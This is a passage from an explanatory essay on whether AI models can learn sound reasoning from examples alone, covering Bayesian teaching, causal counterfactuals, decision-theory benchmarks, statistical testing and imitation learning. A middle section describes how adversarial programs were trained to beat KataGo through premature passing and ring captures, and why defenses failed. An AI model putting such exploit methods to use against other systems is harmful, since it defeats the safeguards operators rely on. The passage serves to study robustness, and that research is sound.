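| Gemma 2 9B, Bayesian guesses | 57 | 76 | 66 | 73 |
| Llama 3 8B, original | 36 | 38 | 41 | 59 |
| Llama 3 8B, right answers | 48 | 62 | 56 | 63 |
| Llama 3 8B, Bayesian guesses | 57 | 75 | 65 | 70 |
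| Qwen 2.5 7B, original | 37 | 37 | 36 | 43 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, right answers | 43 | 53 | 48 | 66 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Bayesian guesses | 55 | 68 | 59 | 69 |

Models trained on the Bayesian guesses did better every time than models trained on the right answers, by 13 to 15 points on the final round of flights, even though the guesses were often wrong. This is probably because the right answer in an early round depends on preferences the model can't know yet, so a model trained on it can't learn much about using evidence. The Bayesian guess depends only on the evidence so far, so a model can learn how to get from that evidence to the guess.

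Other checks suggest that the models learned more than a list of popular flights. Those trained on Bayesian guesses agreed with the Bayesian Assistant about 80% of the time. The Gemma version also learned more from informative choices, such as one between flights that differ in a single feature, than from less informative ones, which the original Gemma did not. The models trained this way also rated a customer's preferences on a scale of 1 to 5 more accurately than the others.

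The shopping results are the most relevant to whether examples can replace a theory. Shoppers wanted real products with features such as "machine washable", and nobody could write an exact Bayesian program for so many possible preferences. The models still applied some of what they had learned from flights, but the advantage over training on right answers was smaller here, at 12 points for Gemma, 7 for Llama and 3 for Qwen. Training directly on shopping examples worked even better, so a formal standard is most useful where good examples of the task itself are scarce or expensive.

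The team also ran the test with 500 real people as customers, and the Bayesian Assistant, the formally correct program, was no longer ahead. It assumed that customers always follow their preferences and that all preferences are equally common. Real people sometimes chose flights that contradicted their stated preferences, and most preferred cheap ones. The original models did well from the start by assuming a preference for cheap flights, though they didn't improve over the rounds. Models trained on the Assistant's guesses kept useful knowledge about people that the Assistant never had, and they did better than it did. Qiu and colleagues attribute this to the trained models' greater tolerance of inconsistent choices.

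This is the most direct evidence so far that a formal standard can add something to examples, even when the model learns purely by imitation. But it supports a more modest use of theory than Zhu had in mind. The theory supplied good examples in a small setting where researchers could calculate the right response, but it didn't certify the model trained on them, whose responses still differed from its teacher's about one time in five. The models were small and are now old, and the study left open whether larger models or those trained to reason at length would gain as much.

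*Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (November 2026), a later paper on the same idea, shows that the usual measure of imitation can be misleading. Researchers trained students on several teachers, including Bayesian ones and an ordinary language model, Llama 3.1 70B. In a game about identifying a hidden circuit by asking questions, Llama succeeded within 18 turns only 0.2% of the time. In another, about film preferences, it opened with the same pair of films in 38% of games. Yet the paper reports that Llama's students had the lowest prediction error, because Llama was the easiest teacher to predict. A developer who chose a teacher by how accurately its students copied it would have picked Llama.

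## Can a model learn counterfactual reasoning without agreed rules for it?

Qiu's team could build a teacher because Bayes' rule determines the right response to each new piece of evidence. Only some kinds of counterfactual reasoning have a comparable rule. "If I had left ten minutes earlier, I would have caught the train" is a causal counterfactual, and the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed a formal standard for these. "If I chose differently, what would an exact copy of me choose?" is a logical counterfactual, because the two choices are connected by logic rather than by cause and effect, and no accepted theory covers this kind.

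### Pearl's three steps

Pearl's method starts from a set of equations, each showing how a quantity depends on its causes and on unmeasured background factors. Suppose Y = X + U, where X is the cause, Y is the effect and U is the background. Someone observes X = 1 and Y = 3, and wants to know what Y would have been if X had been 0.

1. Infer the background. Since 3 = 1 + U, U must be 2.
2. Change the cause. Replace whatever normally determines X with X = 0, and leave the rest alone.
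3. Predict. Y would have been 0 + 2 = 2.

The first step makes this different from an ordinary forecast. *Counterfactuals*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Lübeck, gives the example of a student called Joe, who has an encouragement score of X = 0.5, a homework score of H = 1 and an exam score of Y = 1.5. The equation for exam scores is Y = 0.7X + 0.4H + U, so Joe's U is 1.5 − 0.35 − 0.4 = 0.75. With twice as much homework, Joe would have scored 0.35 + 0.8 + 0.75 = 1.90. For a student with the same encouragement, the same doubled homework and a U of 0, the equation predicts only 1.15. The counterfactual score is higher because it keeps Joe's own U, which represents whatever else raised Joe's score.

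The method also works for the missed train, but someone must first decide whether leaving earlier would have meant skipping breakfast. That decision is part of choosing the equations, and the formal criterion covers only the calculation made from them.

### What data can't settle

*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) sorts causal questions into Pearl's three levels: seeing, doing and imagining. In one of its examples, a quarter of patients have a natural resistance to a disease. Patients who take a certain drug survive only if they have this resistance. Without the drug, 70% of resistant patients and 30% of the others survive. Doctors mostly give the drug to patients with high blood pressure, which only resistant patients have.

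- **Seeing:** 74% of the patients who took the drug survived, compared with 32% of those who didn't.
- **Doing:** If an official gave everyone the drug, 25% would survive. If nobody took it, 40% would.
- **Imagining:** Of the untreated patients who died, about 2% would have survived with the drug. Of the untreated patients who survived, about 89% would have died with it.

The drug looks excellent at the first level only because doctors chose the right patients for it. A randomized trial would correct that impression but couldn't provide the third-level answers. As Pearl pointed out in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), nobody can rerun an experiment on treated patients to see how they would have done without the drug.

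Suppose half the patients in a large trial survive with a drug and half survive without it. The drug may do nothing, or it may save half the patients and kill the other half, who would have recovered without it. The trial results would be the same either way. But a patient who took the drug and died would have died anyway in the first case and lived without it in the second.

The causal hierarchy theorem generalizes this point. For almost any set of causal mechanisms, even complete data from one level leave some questions at the next level open. Here "almost any" means that if someone drew the mechanisms at random from any smooth distribution, the chance of drawing an exception would be zero. Bareinboim and colleagues add that causal inference is still possible, because suitable assumptions about the mechanisms can supply the missing information.

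### Reading about other people's experiments

The theorem seems to be a problem for a model that learns by predicting text. Pearl argued that a system that only fits observed data stays at the first level, whatever objective its developers choose. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, replied that text isn't purely observational. A paper about a drug trial describes what happened when researchers intervened, and its data remain experimental for somebody who only reads the paper. The same is true of a programmer's account of finding a bug.

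To test the idea, the researchers trained an agent purely by imitation. In each episode, five variables, A to E, influenced one another in a new random pattern. An expert set each variable in turn, observed the effects, and then took the action that would raise a chosen target the most. In the training examples, D never influenced E, even indirectly. The researchers then tested the agent on systems where D strongly influenced E. The agent ran its experiments, found the unfamiliar link and used it to earn close to the maximum reward. Its choices also matched the expert's more closely than did simple rules such as repeating whichever action had given the target its highest value.

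Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only to predict text. It had to find out by experiment whether color, shape or texture determined the reward. The four examples in its prompt covered only two of these features. Chinchilla could still identify the third, but only when the examples included explanations or reasoning.

These systems were small and simple, and the agent needed to run its own experiments during the test. Imitation taught it a method for answering second-level questions. Third-level questions also require assumptions about mechanisms. Text plausibly supplies many of these assumptions, since textbooks print the equations.

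### When coping with change requires a causal model

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, asked what must be true of an agent that already copes well with change, regardless of how it learned to. They measured performance by regret, δ, how much less the agent earns on average than the best possible policy would. They proved that an agent with low regret across a large enough range of changes must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. If δ is zero, someone could recover the exact model from the agent's choices alone. For small δ, the possible error in the recovered probabilities grows in proportion to δ.

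A simplified example shows how choices can reveal a causal model. A program earns a point for correctly guessing whether a patient is sick, without any information about symptoms. An experimenter tells it that someone has deliberately infected a random fraction q of the patients. If the natural rate of illness is p, then q + (1 − q)p of the patients are now sick, and the program should switch its guess from "healthy" to "sick" when this fraction passes one half. If it switches at q = 3/8, p must be 0.2. The experimenter then adds that everyone has received a vaccine. If the program now switches at q = 4/9, p must be 0.1, so the program has in effect learned that the vaccine halves the rate of illness. The proof uses switching points of this kind to reconstruct the whole network of causes.

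The theorem has demanding conditions:

- The agent must cope with changes to every variable that matters, including ones it can't observe, and with random mixtures of those changes. It does get to know which change has occurred.
- The best decision must depend on the state of the environment.
- The decision must not alter the environment on the way to the outcome. A diagnosis usually meets this condition, but a treatment does not.
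- A few finely balanced environments are exceptions.

Richens and Everitt expected the result to hold without the third condition. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper, *Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation*. "Mediation" is the technical term for decisions that work through the environment.

Here, unusually, competence does imply something close to the formal structure. But the model the theorem recovers belongs to the second level. It predicts what a treatment would do to a population, and by the causal hierarchy theorem it generally can't determine what would have happened to a particular patient under a different treatment. The recovery result concerns the information in an agent's choices, so it doesn't show that the agent carries out Pearl's three steps or stores anything like a causal diagram.

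The theorem gives only limited help against Zhu's no-guarantee claim. It assumes that an agent copes with all these changes, which is what Zhu wanted to establish, and concludes that the agent has a good causal model. A developer who has tested the agent on only some of the changes can conclude much less.

### If Paris were in Spain

Direct tests of language models often measure the more basic ability to accept a changed premise and follow it through. In *Reasoning Elicitation in Language Models via Counterfactual Feedback*, Hüyük, Xu and colleagues (2025) asked Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, whether each number from 1 to 100 is divisible by six, and whether it would be if three were also one of its prime factors. For 8, the answer to the second question is yes, because the new number would have both two and three as factors. The model made disproportionately more mistakes on the second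 question.

Hüyük and colleagues argue that testing factual and counterfactual questions separately can hide a failure. To recognize that a cause was necessary for an effect, a model has to get right, for the same case, both that the effect happened and that it would not have happened without the cause. A model that always gets exactly one of these right could score 50% on each kind of question and never identify a necessary cause. So they also trained models on factual and counterfactual questions in pairs. Models that had practiced how A affects B and how B affects C could often work out how A affects C, but they were worse at inferring a missing link from the whole chain.

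Premises that contradict common knowledge cause a different difficulty. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) uses the question "If Paris was in Spain, what language would be spoken in Paris?" To answer it, a model has to set aside the stored fact that Paris is in France while still using the fact that people in Spain speak Spanish. According to *The Illusion of What If* (2026), models often fall back on real-world facts in such cases. *Better Think Thrice* (2026) attributes this to the training data, which mostly contain factual questions and answers. This is compatible with what Lampinen's team found, because text can describe many drug trials and still contain very few premises that contradict common knowledge.

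The expected answer is presumably "Spanish", but a thoughtful person might object that Parisians would still speak French if the border had moved last week. The question doesn't specify what else changes along with the premise. *The Illusion of What If* describes two benchmarks that deal with this differently. CounterBench uses formal settings where the answer follows from stated rules, while CRASS relies on a pre-formal standard, using answers that people have validated. The paper also warns that on open-ended questions a model can sound plausible while drifting away from the premise or reversing cause and effect, which a check of the final answer may miss.

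### When the reasoner is part of the question

Pearl's second step changes one thing and leaves the rest alone. Its meaning is much less clear when the thing to change is the output of a computation that also runs elsewhere.

Soares and Fallenstein illustrate the problem with a prisoner's dilemma between a program and a perfect copy of itself. The two choose at the same time and can't communicate. The table shows the program's points in one version of the game.

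| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Program cooperates | 1 | −1 |
| Program defects | 2 | 0 |

Causal decision theory evaluates a choice by what it causes. When an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself, the theory holds the copy's choice fixed, so defecting always scores one point more. But the copy runs the same code, so either both cooperate and get 1 point each, or both defect and get 0. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that defecting is a mistake, and that a good theory of counterfactuals must change both choices together. They couldn't define in general which choices should change together. They ask whether the same algorithm in another programming language counts as a copy, and how to treat an opponent that makes the same choice only 98% of the time.

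Evidential decision theory needs no definition because it treats the choice as evidence about the opponent. With a 98% match, cooperating earns an expected 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96 points and defecting earns 0.02 × 2 = 0.04. Cooperating has the higher expected score whenever the match is above 75%. Critics object that the theory treats mere correlations as reasons to act. If a gene caused both cancer and a taste for smoking, and smoking itself were harmless, then smoking would still be evidence of having the gene, and the theory seems to imply that one shouldn't smoke.

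Defining "if I did this" by ordinary logic fails in a stranger way, which researchers call the five-and-ten problem. A program can take and keep either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It has access to its own code and searches for a proof of a sentence of the form "if I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y". If it finds one where x is greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. Given enough time to search, the program takes the $5, even though this rule seems to guarantee the $10.

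1. In formal logic, "if A, then B" counts as true whenever A is false.
2. Let S be the sentence "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0".
3. Suppose the program finds a proof of S. It then takes the $5, because 5 is greater than 0.
4. The first half of S is then true, since the program gets $5. The second half is true as well, because the program does not take the $10.
5. So if S has a proof that the program can find, S is true. The program can prove this much by studying its own code.
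6. By Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, a formal system that can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" can also prove S. The program therefore finds a proof of S and takes the $5.

This proof has no errors, and a proof assistant would accept it. But the program compares its options using the "if" of formal logic, which makes any statement that begins "if the program takes the $10" true when the program doesn't take it. A formal criterion for proof therefore doesn't prevent bad reasoning about what to do.

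Pearl's method handles this case easily, because setting the choice to $10 makes the payment $10. But the same method leads an agent to defect against a copy of itself. Logical induction doesn't settle the matter either, since it assigns probabilities to claims and doesn't define what would follow from a false one. There are partial results for programs that read each other's source code and act on what they can prove about the opponent. Soares and Fallenstein describe some that cooperate reliably in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma without becoming easy to exploit.

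### What models make of Newcomb's problem

The best-known puzzle of this kind is Newcomb's problem. A clear box holds $1,000. A closed box holds $1 million if a very accurate predictor expected the player to take only that box, and nothing if it expected the player to take both. Causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes, because the money is already in place and the clear box adds $1,000 either way. Evidential decision theory recommends taking only the closed box ("one-boxing"). If the predictor is right 99% of the time, one-boxers get $990,000 on average and people who take both get $11,000.

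In 2024 Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues published DTBench, a set of questions about situations like this. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes it as 407 capability questions with objectively correct answers and 130 attitude questions without them. A capability question might ask what evidential decision theory recommends, and an attitude question might ask whether to one-box. Only the capability questions count toward the score, so a model can't gain or lose points by taking a side on a question philosophers still disagree about.

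*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of the capability questions correctly, compared with 40% for random guessing. Models have therefore learned to reason very well about these situations when experts agree on the answer, even though nobody has a formal theory of the logical counterfactuals involved.

On the disputed questions, models mostly favor the evidential option. *Lielo valodas modeļu lēmumu teorētiskā uzvedība Ņūkomba tipa problēmās*, a University of Latvia thesis, gave 15 models 64 Newcomb-like problems, and on average 84% of their answers favored that option. According to *Every major LLM is a 1 box smoking thirder*, an early 2026 follow-up to a 2024 study, the earlier study found that more capable models were more likely to one-box.

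Better reasoners may favor one-boxing for reasons other than its being correct. The models in the Latvian thesis answered 93.8% of questions about evidential decision theory correctly, but only 48.7% of those about causal decision theory, so some may have favored the theory they understood better. The preference may also be shallow. *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing* mentions pilot results in which models cooperated with a copy less often than they one-boxed, though the two problems have much the same structure.

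The attitude questions are imperfect too. In an example from Cooper, an AI assistant notices that a programmer's code will produce an agent that favors causal decision theory, and the question is whether the assistant must warn her. Claude Opus 4.7 answered "No" all four times. That answer counts as the causal one, but it could just as well reflect a view about when assistants should speak up.

*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* shows how easily training can change such attitudes. Researchers had the model Kimi K2.6 play the game in the table above against copies of itself. For each prompt, they sampled 16 attempts, graded each by its average points against the other 15, and reinforced those that beat the group's average.

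Suppose eight of the 16 cooperate. Each cooperator faces seven other cooperators and eight defectors, and averages (7 − 8)/15, or about −0.07 points. Each defector faces eight cooperators and seven other defectors, and averages 16/15, or about 1.07. Training therefore favors defection, even though each would earn 1 point if all 16 cooperated and 0 if all 16 defected.

The training also changed Kimi's answers outside the game. Kimi became 3.4 times as likely to name causal decision theory when the researchers asked which theory is correct. On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 answers moved from the evidential side to the causal side and two moved the other way. The researchers designed the setup to make the effect easy to detect, and they think it very unlikely that developers would train a commercial model on this exact game. But ordinary training with several interacting models might push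 them in the same direction, even if no one has decided that causal decision theory is right.

The researchers also put the open question to two stronger models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Both chose functional decision theory 100 times out of 100. An agent following this theory chooses as if it were setting the output of its own algorithm everywhere that algorithm runs, so applying the theory in general requires a theory of logical counterfactuals, which nobody has worked out yet.

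## Does success on tested cases guarantee anything about new ones?

Models now score above 90% on abstraction puzzles and on questions about decision theory, although nobody had an agreed definition of good reasoning to train them with. Zhu's claim that such success guarantees nothing about new cases is too strong as worded. A test record with no mistakes supports a limited guarantee, like the one the post office had after its model read 1,000 letters correctly.

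If a model's true error rate is p, its chance of answering 3,000 randomly chosen questions without a mistake is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which is about 5% when p is 0.1%. A tester who sees no mistakes in 3,000 questions can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 0.1%. In general, after n questions with no mistakes, the upper limit at the same confidence level is roughly 3/n. This method requires someone who can mark the answers, and it doesn't test whether the reasoning is sound, because a model can reach a right answer through invalid steps.

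As with the letters, new questions must come from the same source as the tested ones. The division errors in Intel's Pentium chip, released in 1993, show how much this can matter. Pratt (1995), in *Anatomy of the Pentium Bug*, put the error rate for random numbers at one division in 9 billion. In random calculations that started from the number 1, the rate was about one in 4 million. When both numbers were whole numbers up to 100 minus a millionth, as in 4.999999 divided by 14.999999, it was about one in 400.

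Intel estimated that a typical user would see an error once every 27,000 years. IBM, which had a competing chip, estimated once every few days. *Intel's $475 million error* (2024) mostly sides with Intel, because IBM seems to have chosen numbers that trigger the fault. But nobody could settle the disagreement by testing the chip alone, because how often users would see an error depended on what they used the chip for.

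### Long chains and hidden weak parts

An error rate of 0.1% is low for a single answer but not for a long argument. An argument of 1,000 steps, each with that error rate, has about a 37% chance of being right (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). To show that the chance is at least 95%, a tester would need about 58,000 error-free trials of a single step instead of 3,000. These figures assume that mistakes are independent and that nobody catches one along the way.

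Zhu's own example was a plan with 20 parts. The planners believe each part has a 99.9% chance of working, so they expect the plan to succeed with probability 0.999²⁰, or about 98%. But they have overlooked some unusual cases, and three of the parts have only an 80% chance. The plan's true chance of success is 0.999¹⁷ × 0.8³, or about 50%. With 100 parts and the same share of weak ones, it would be about 3%.

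Testing could find parts this weak quite easily. A part that fails one time in five has only a 4% chance of passing 14 realistic tests. But planners who overlooked an unusual case will probably leave it out of the tests too. Testing each part separately may also fail to reproduce the conditions that the other 19 create. Zhu's arithmetic is therefore a good argument against trusting careful thought alone, but it is a reason to distrust tests only if they differ from real conditions.

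### An opponent who looks for weak spots

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) measured what happens in Go when somebody chooses the new cases to cause failure. The researchers attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which had learned by playing against itself. They trained a second program, the adversary, by having it play against a frozen copy of KataGo and learn only from its own moves. The adversary could look up how KataGo's network would respond to a position, but it couldn't see the network's internal numbers.

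The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. A simple rule about when to pass stopped this completely. The team then trained a new adversary against the repaired program. This one led KataGo to build a large ring of stones and leave it unprotected, then captured the ring.

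The ring attack won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 "visits" per move, a measure of how much it searches. At that setting KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. Even at 10 million visits, which can take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer, the attack won 72% of 50 games. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning was typically above 99% for most of a game it lost, often until one move before the capture.

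The adversary is otherwise a poor player, and human amateurs beat it. A Go expert on the team learned the trick from its games and, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

KataGo's 99% confidence may well have been accurate against ordinary opponents. People had used the program since 2019, and as far as Wang's team knew, nobody had exploited the weakness. The statistical guarantee never covered an opponent who searches for bad positions, so it didn't fail in these games. But a developer who had relied on KataGo's record or confidence would have been badly wrong about them.

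Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defenses in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* For the first, KataGo's developer had already added positions from the ring attack to the program's training. The resulting program never lost to the original adversary, but after the adversary was trained further, it won 92% of games. That extra training used only 8% as much computing power as the defense. For the second defense, the team trained attacker and defender against each other in turn for nine rounds. For the third, they built a new Go program on a transformer, the type of network behind language models, in case KataGo's older type of network was at fault.

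The table shows how often newly trained attackers won when each defended program searched 65,536 visits per move.

| Defense | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|
| Training on positions from the attack | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | 42% |
| A different type of network | 78% |

All three of these attackers used versions of the ring. People find the versions much alike and can easily learn to defend against them, but a program that had learned to stop one often lost to the next. Another attacker won 91% of its games at 512 visits with a new trick, in which KataGo needlessly gave away two stones.

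Shah's argument from iteration, that developers can see a failure and repair it, held for each attack but not for the weakness behind them. Tseng's team found that blocking any fixed attack took little computing power, so training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually produce a secure program. But in the nine-round defense, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to stop them. The experiments cover versions of KataGo up to May 2024, and later ones may be harder to beat.

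Go also shows that a formal criterion is not enough for a guarantee. The rules determine who won any finished game, and a full tree of moves, like Shannon's for chess, defines perfect play exactly. But nobody can prove that KataGo's network comes close to perfect play. Similarly, a theory of good reasoning would not give developers a guarantee unless they could also check a real system against it.

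### Finding mistakes without an answer key

A partial criterion can still expose errors. Nobody can calculate the exact value of most chess positions, but if a position has no pawns and neither side can castle, turning the board around should not change its value. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr used rules like this in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) to test Leela Chess Zero, an engine that plays far better than any person. Leela scores positions from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. When two scores that should match are far apart, at least one must be wrong, even if no human can tell which.

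| Change to the position | Scores differ by more than 0.05 | Scores differ by more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Rotate or mirror a board without pawns | 20.2% | 0.09% |
| Play the move Leela recommends | 19.5% | 0.03% |
| Play the only legal move | 6.3% | 0.01% |
| Exchange White's and Black's positions | 0.4% | under 0.01% |

Large differences were rare, but some were severe. In one position from a master-level game, Leela's estimate of Black's chance of winning fell from 68% to 0% after Black played the move Leela had recommended. Giving Leela eight times as much search reduced the number of failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. When the researchers used an algorithm to evolve difficult positions instead of picking them at random, they found up to nine times as many failures. As in Go, random testing overstated how well the program would do against someone looking for its weaknesses.

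Language models have done much worse at judging chess positions consistently. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025) asked six models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to score 500 positions without pawns before and after the board was rotated 180 degrees. Even the most consistent model gave scores within three pawns of each other for only 10.6% of the pairs. The models often called the rotated position illegal, in many cases because they counted a second king that wasn't there. Five of the six answered without reasoning first, so these results probably understate what newer models can do when they think at length.

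The method also works where the right answer is unknown or disputed. Fluri's team asked GPT-4 for the probability that an event would happen and, separately, that it would not. The two should add up to 100%, but the total was off by more than 20 percentage points for 10.9% of the questions. In 78 of 1,560 bail cases, GPT-3.5 refused bail to a suspect but granted it after the researchers made the suspect's criminal record worse.

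Passing such checks proves much less than failing them. An engine that scored every position as a draw would pass all four chess checks. Training a model to pass them may not help much. When Fluri's team prompted GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite, its failures on opposites fell to 2.9%, but its failures on reworded questions rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) measured contradictions in a model's forecasts by the guaranteed profit a trader could make from them, much as in the market Garrabrant's team imagined. Models with fewer contradictions tended to forecast better, and for some checks the correlation was above 0.9. But when they adjusted a model's forecasts to remove one kind of contradiction, other kinds remained and the forecasts became no more accurate. Consistency therefore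 seems more useful for comparing models than as a target for improving them.

### Combining rules that are only mostly right

Leslie Valiant, a Harvard computer scientist who helped found the mathematical theory of learning from examples, has proposed a way to extend statistical guarantees from single steps to whole arguments. In *Enhanced and Efficient Reasoning in Large Learning Models* (2026), Valiant argues that ordinary training and testing justify trusting a language model's fluency but not the content of what it writes.

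People can tell that Aristotle didn't own a coffee machine even if they have never read about what Greek philosophers owned. Valiant presumes that they do this by chaining rules they learned separately. His theory, Robust Logic, describes when such chaining is justified. For example, a system might learn from stories that if Bob insults Joe and Sue likes Joe, Sue will take revenge on Bob. The full rule must also cover the other common reasons for revenge, because the system has to predict both when revenge happens and when it doesn't.

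If a system has learned each rule to 90% accuracy, a conclusion that depends on two of them is guaranteed to be at least 80% accurate. Each rule fails in at most 10% of cases, so one or both fail in at most 20%, whether or not the failures are independent. With ten such rules the guarantee falls to zero, and a conclusion that depends on 20 rules needs each to be 99% accurate for the same 80% guarantee.

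The bound also assumes that the rules stay accurate throughout the chain. Suppose a second rule, learned from stories that describe acts of revenge, predicts that the avenger will be arrested. In the chain, the system has only inferred that Sue took revenge. If inferred cases differ from the ones in the stories, the second rule may be much less than 90% accurate. Ordinary testing also depends on new cases resembling earlier ones. This condition is hardest to meet in unfamiliar situations, where Valiant thinks reasoning matters most.

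To make such rules easier to learn, Valiant would add labels to the text before training. In "Bob insulted Joe", one label would mark Bob as the insulter and another would mark Joe as the person insulted. He proved that, with these labels, a class of efficiently learnable formulas can express a core set of rules, provided that no relation occurs twice in the same scene. He expects the method to work more widely but describes it as a partial, heuristic version of Robust Logic that still needs experiments.

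If it works, it would give Zhu part of what he wanted. The theory would cover how rules combine, and the rules would come from examples. Nobody would need a complete definition of good reasoning. But the guarantee would still be statistical, and an opponent could look for the cases where the rules fail.

### What a proof leaves open

Formal verification, which Intel adopted after the Pentium error, offers a stronger guarantee than testing. A proof can cover every possible input, including those an opponent picks, so the guarantee holds wherever new cases come from. But the formal statement itself may be the wrong one, as with the false Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem.

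The Pentium chip used a fast version of long division. At each step, it looked up the next digit of the answer in a table of 2,048 entries. The designers left some entries at 0 because they believed the chip would never reach them, but five of these should have been 2. Intel blamed a script that had omitted five entries. *Intel's $475 million error* reports that the table, read off the chip with a microscope, has 16 missing entries, 11 of them harmless. Their pattern suggests a mathematical mistake instead, because one of the table's boundaries perfectly follows the wrong line.

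The value of verification depended on which statement the engineers chose to prove. They could have proved that the table matched this line, and the chip would still have made errors. Trying to prove that every division was correct to the last digit would have exposed the problem, because the proof would have failed.

Pratt also concluded that engineers who test every part they believe the chip can reach will still miss any part they wrongly believe it can't reach. He added that a proof people check only by hand can do harm, because it makes a machine-checked proof seem unnecessary. Robert Colwell, who designed a later Intel chip, blamed the bug on a faulty proof of this kind, supposedly about shrinking a table from the previous chip. *Intel's $475 million error* rejects this story because the previous chip had no such table.

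Intel's tests had revealed the fault by May 1994, but the company considered it trivial. That October, the mathematician Thomas Nicely noticed wrong results in his work on prime numbers. By December, public anger had forced Intel to offer everyone a replacement, at a cost of $475 million. In the corrected chip, Intel set the unused entries to 2, so the chip no longer depended on the designers being right about which entries it could reach.

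Division suits formal verification because its specification is short and everyone agrees on it. Zhu wanted assurance that a self-improving AI's successors would keep the intended goals, and nobody has yet stated that property precisely enough to prove it. Engineers could prove a simpler property instead, but they would have to judge, without a proof, whether it was the right one.

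## Can a model that only imitates people reason better than they do?

Tests and formal proofs both need someone who can say what a right answer is. A model that learns purely by imitation has no one to do this, and Zhu claims that it can learn only the rough standards of the people who wrote its examples.

### The arithmetic of copying

The simplest argument for a ceiling is that a perfect copy includes the mistakes. If people answer a certain kind of question correctly 70% of the time, a perfect imitator gives each answer as often as they do, so it is also right 70% of the time. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, proved a general version of this. Their model learns from k experts who are equally likely to answer any question. If it matches their combined behavior perfectly, its expected score R is the average of theirs:

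R = (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_k) / k

A model that perfectly imitates a group of experts will get their average score, which can't exceed the best expert's score. If three experts score 60%, 70% and 80%, the model will score 70%, and more data won't improve that.

The result changes if the model always gives the most common answer instead of reproducing the whole mix. Suppose 11 people are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently. The majority is right if at least six of them are, and the chance of that is

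C(11,6) × 0.7⁶ × 0.3⁵ + … + C(11,11) × 0.7¹¹ ≈ 92%,

where C(11,6) is the number of ways to choose six people from 11. The group does much better than any of its members.

Now suppose the question is a trick one, and 70% of people make the same mistake. A majority vote of 11 people chosen at random is right only about 8% of the time, compared with 30% for one person. Larger groups make both results more extreme. With 101 people, the majority is right more than 99.9% of the time in the first case and less than 0.1% in the second.

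A language model can take this kind of vote by lowering its temperature, a setting that controls how strongly it favors its more probable answers. At temperature 1, it picks each answer as often as its learned probabilities indicate. At a lower temperature τ, it raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. If the right answer has a probability of 40% and two wrong answers have 30% each, a temperature of 0.1 raises the right answer's chance to about 90%. The model can therefore usually be right even when most people are wrong, as long as no single wrong answer is as common as the right one. Lowering the temperature adds no information about which answers are right, so that information still comes only from the examples.

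### Better chess from weak players

Zhang's team tested this on chess. They collected three sets of games from the website Lichess, by players rated up to 1000, 1300 or 1500, and trained a small language model on each set to predict the next move. The models processed the games as text, without a board, the rules or the players' ratings. Each played 300 games against the chess engine Stockfish at three strengths, and lost any game in which it failed to write a legal move in five tries.

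At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and 1300 both reached ratings of about 1500. This is a large gap, since the standard Elo formula predicts that a player rated 450 points above an opponent should score about 93% against them. At high temperatures, the models did not outplay the people they learned from.

The researchers used Stockfish to estimate how much the low temperature helped on each move. On average, it raised the weakest model's chance of winning only from 37.8% to 40.0%, but most of the gain came from a few positions where it helped a lot. This fits the way weak players often lose, by playing reasonably and then making one terrible move. Players blunder in different ways, so the most common move tends to avoid the blunder.

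The third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these players' mistakes were too similar. In common positions, their moves varied less than those of the weaker groups. The team likens a 1000-rated player to a 1500-rated player who makes random slips, but says the same comparison doesn't hold between 1500 and 2000. The explanation is plausible, but it rests on only three sets of games. Alternatively, a small model playing without a board may be unable to get much beyond 1500, whoever it learns from.

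A 1000-rated chess player knows not to leave the queen undefended but sometimes forgets. The models that Zhang and colleagues trained seem to have applied such players' own standards more consistently than the players did. This is enough to show that a model can outperform the people it imitates, but not that imitation can improve the standards themselves. Zhang and colleagues did not claim that their models had found ideas beyond those of a human expert.

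### Combining what different people know

Averaging is one of several ways a model can outperform its sources. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) distinguish three ways: denoising, selection and generalization. They tested each with simulated experts who wrote about a fictional world, so the models could not have learned the facts beforehand.

Denoising is the vote described above. Each expert knew only 20% of the facts and was wrong about the rest, but a model trained on 100 such experts answered more than 80% of questions correctly. The wrong answers were spread across many alternatives, so the right answer was usually still the most common.

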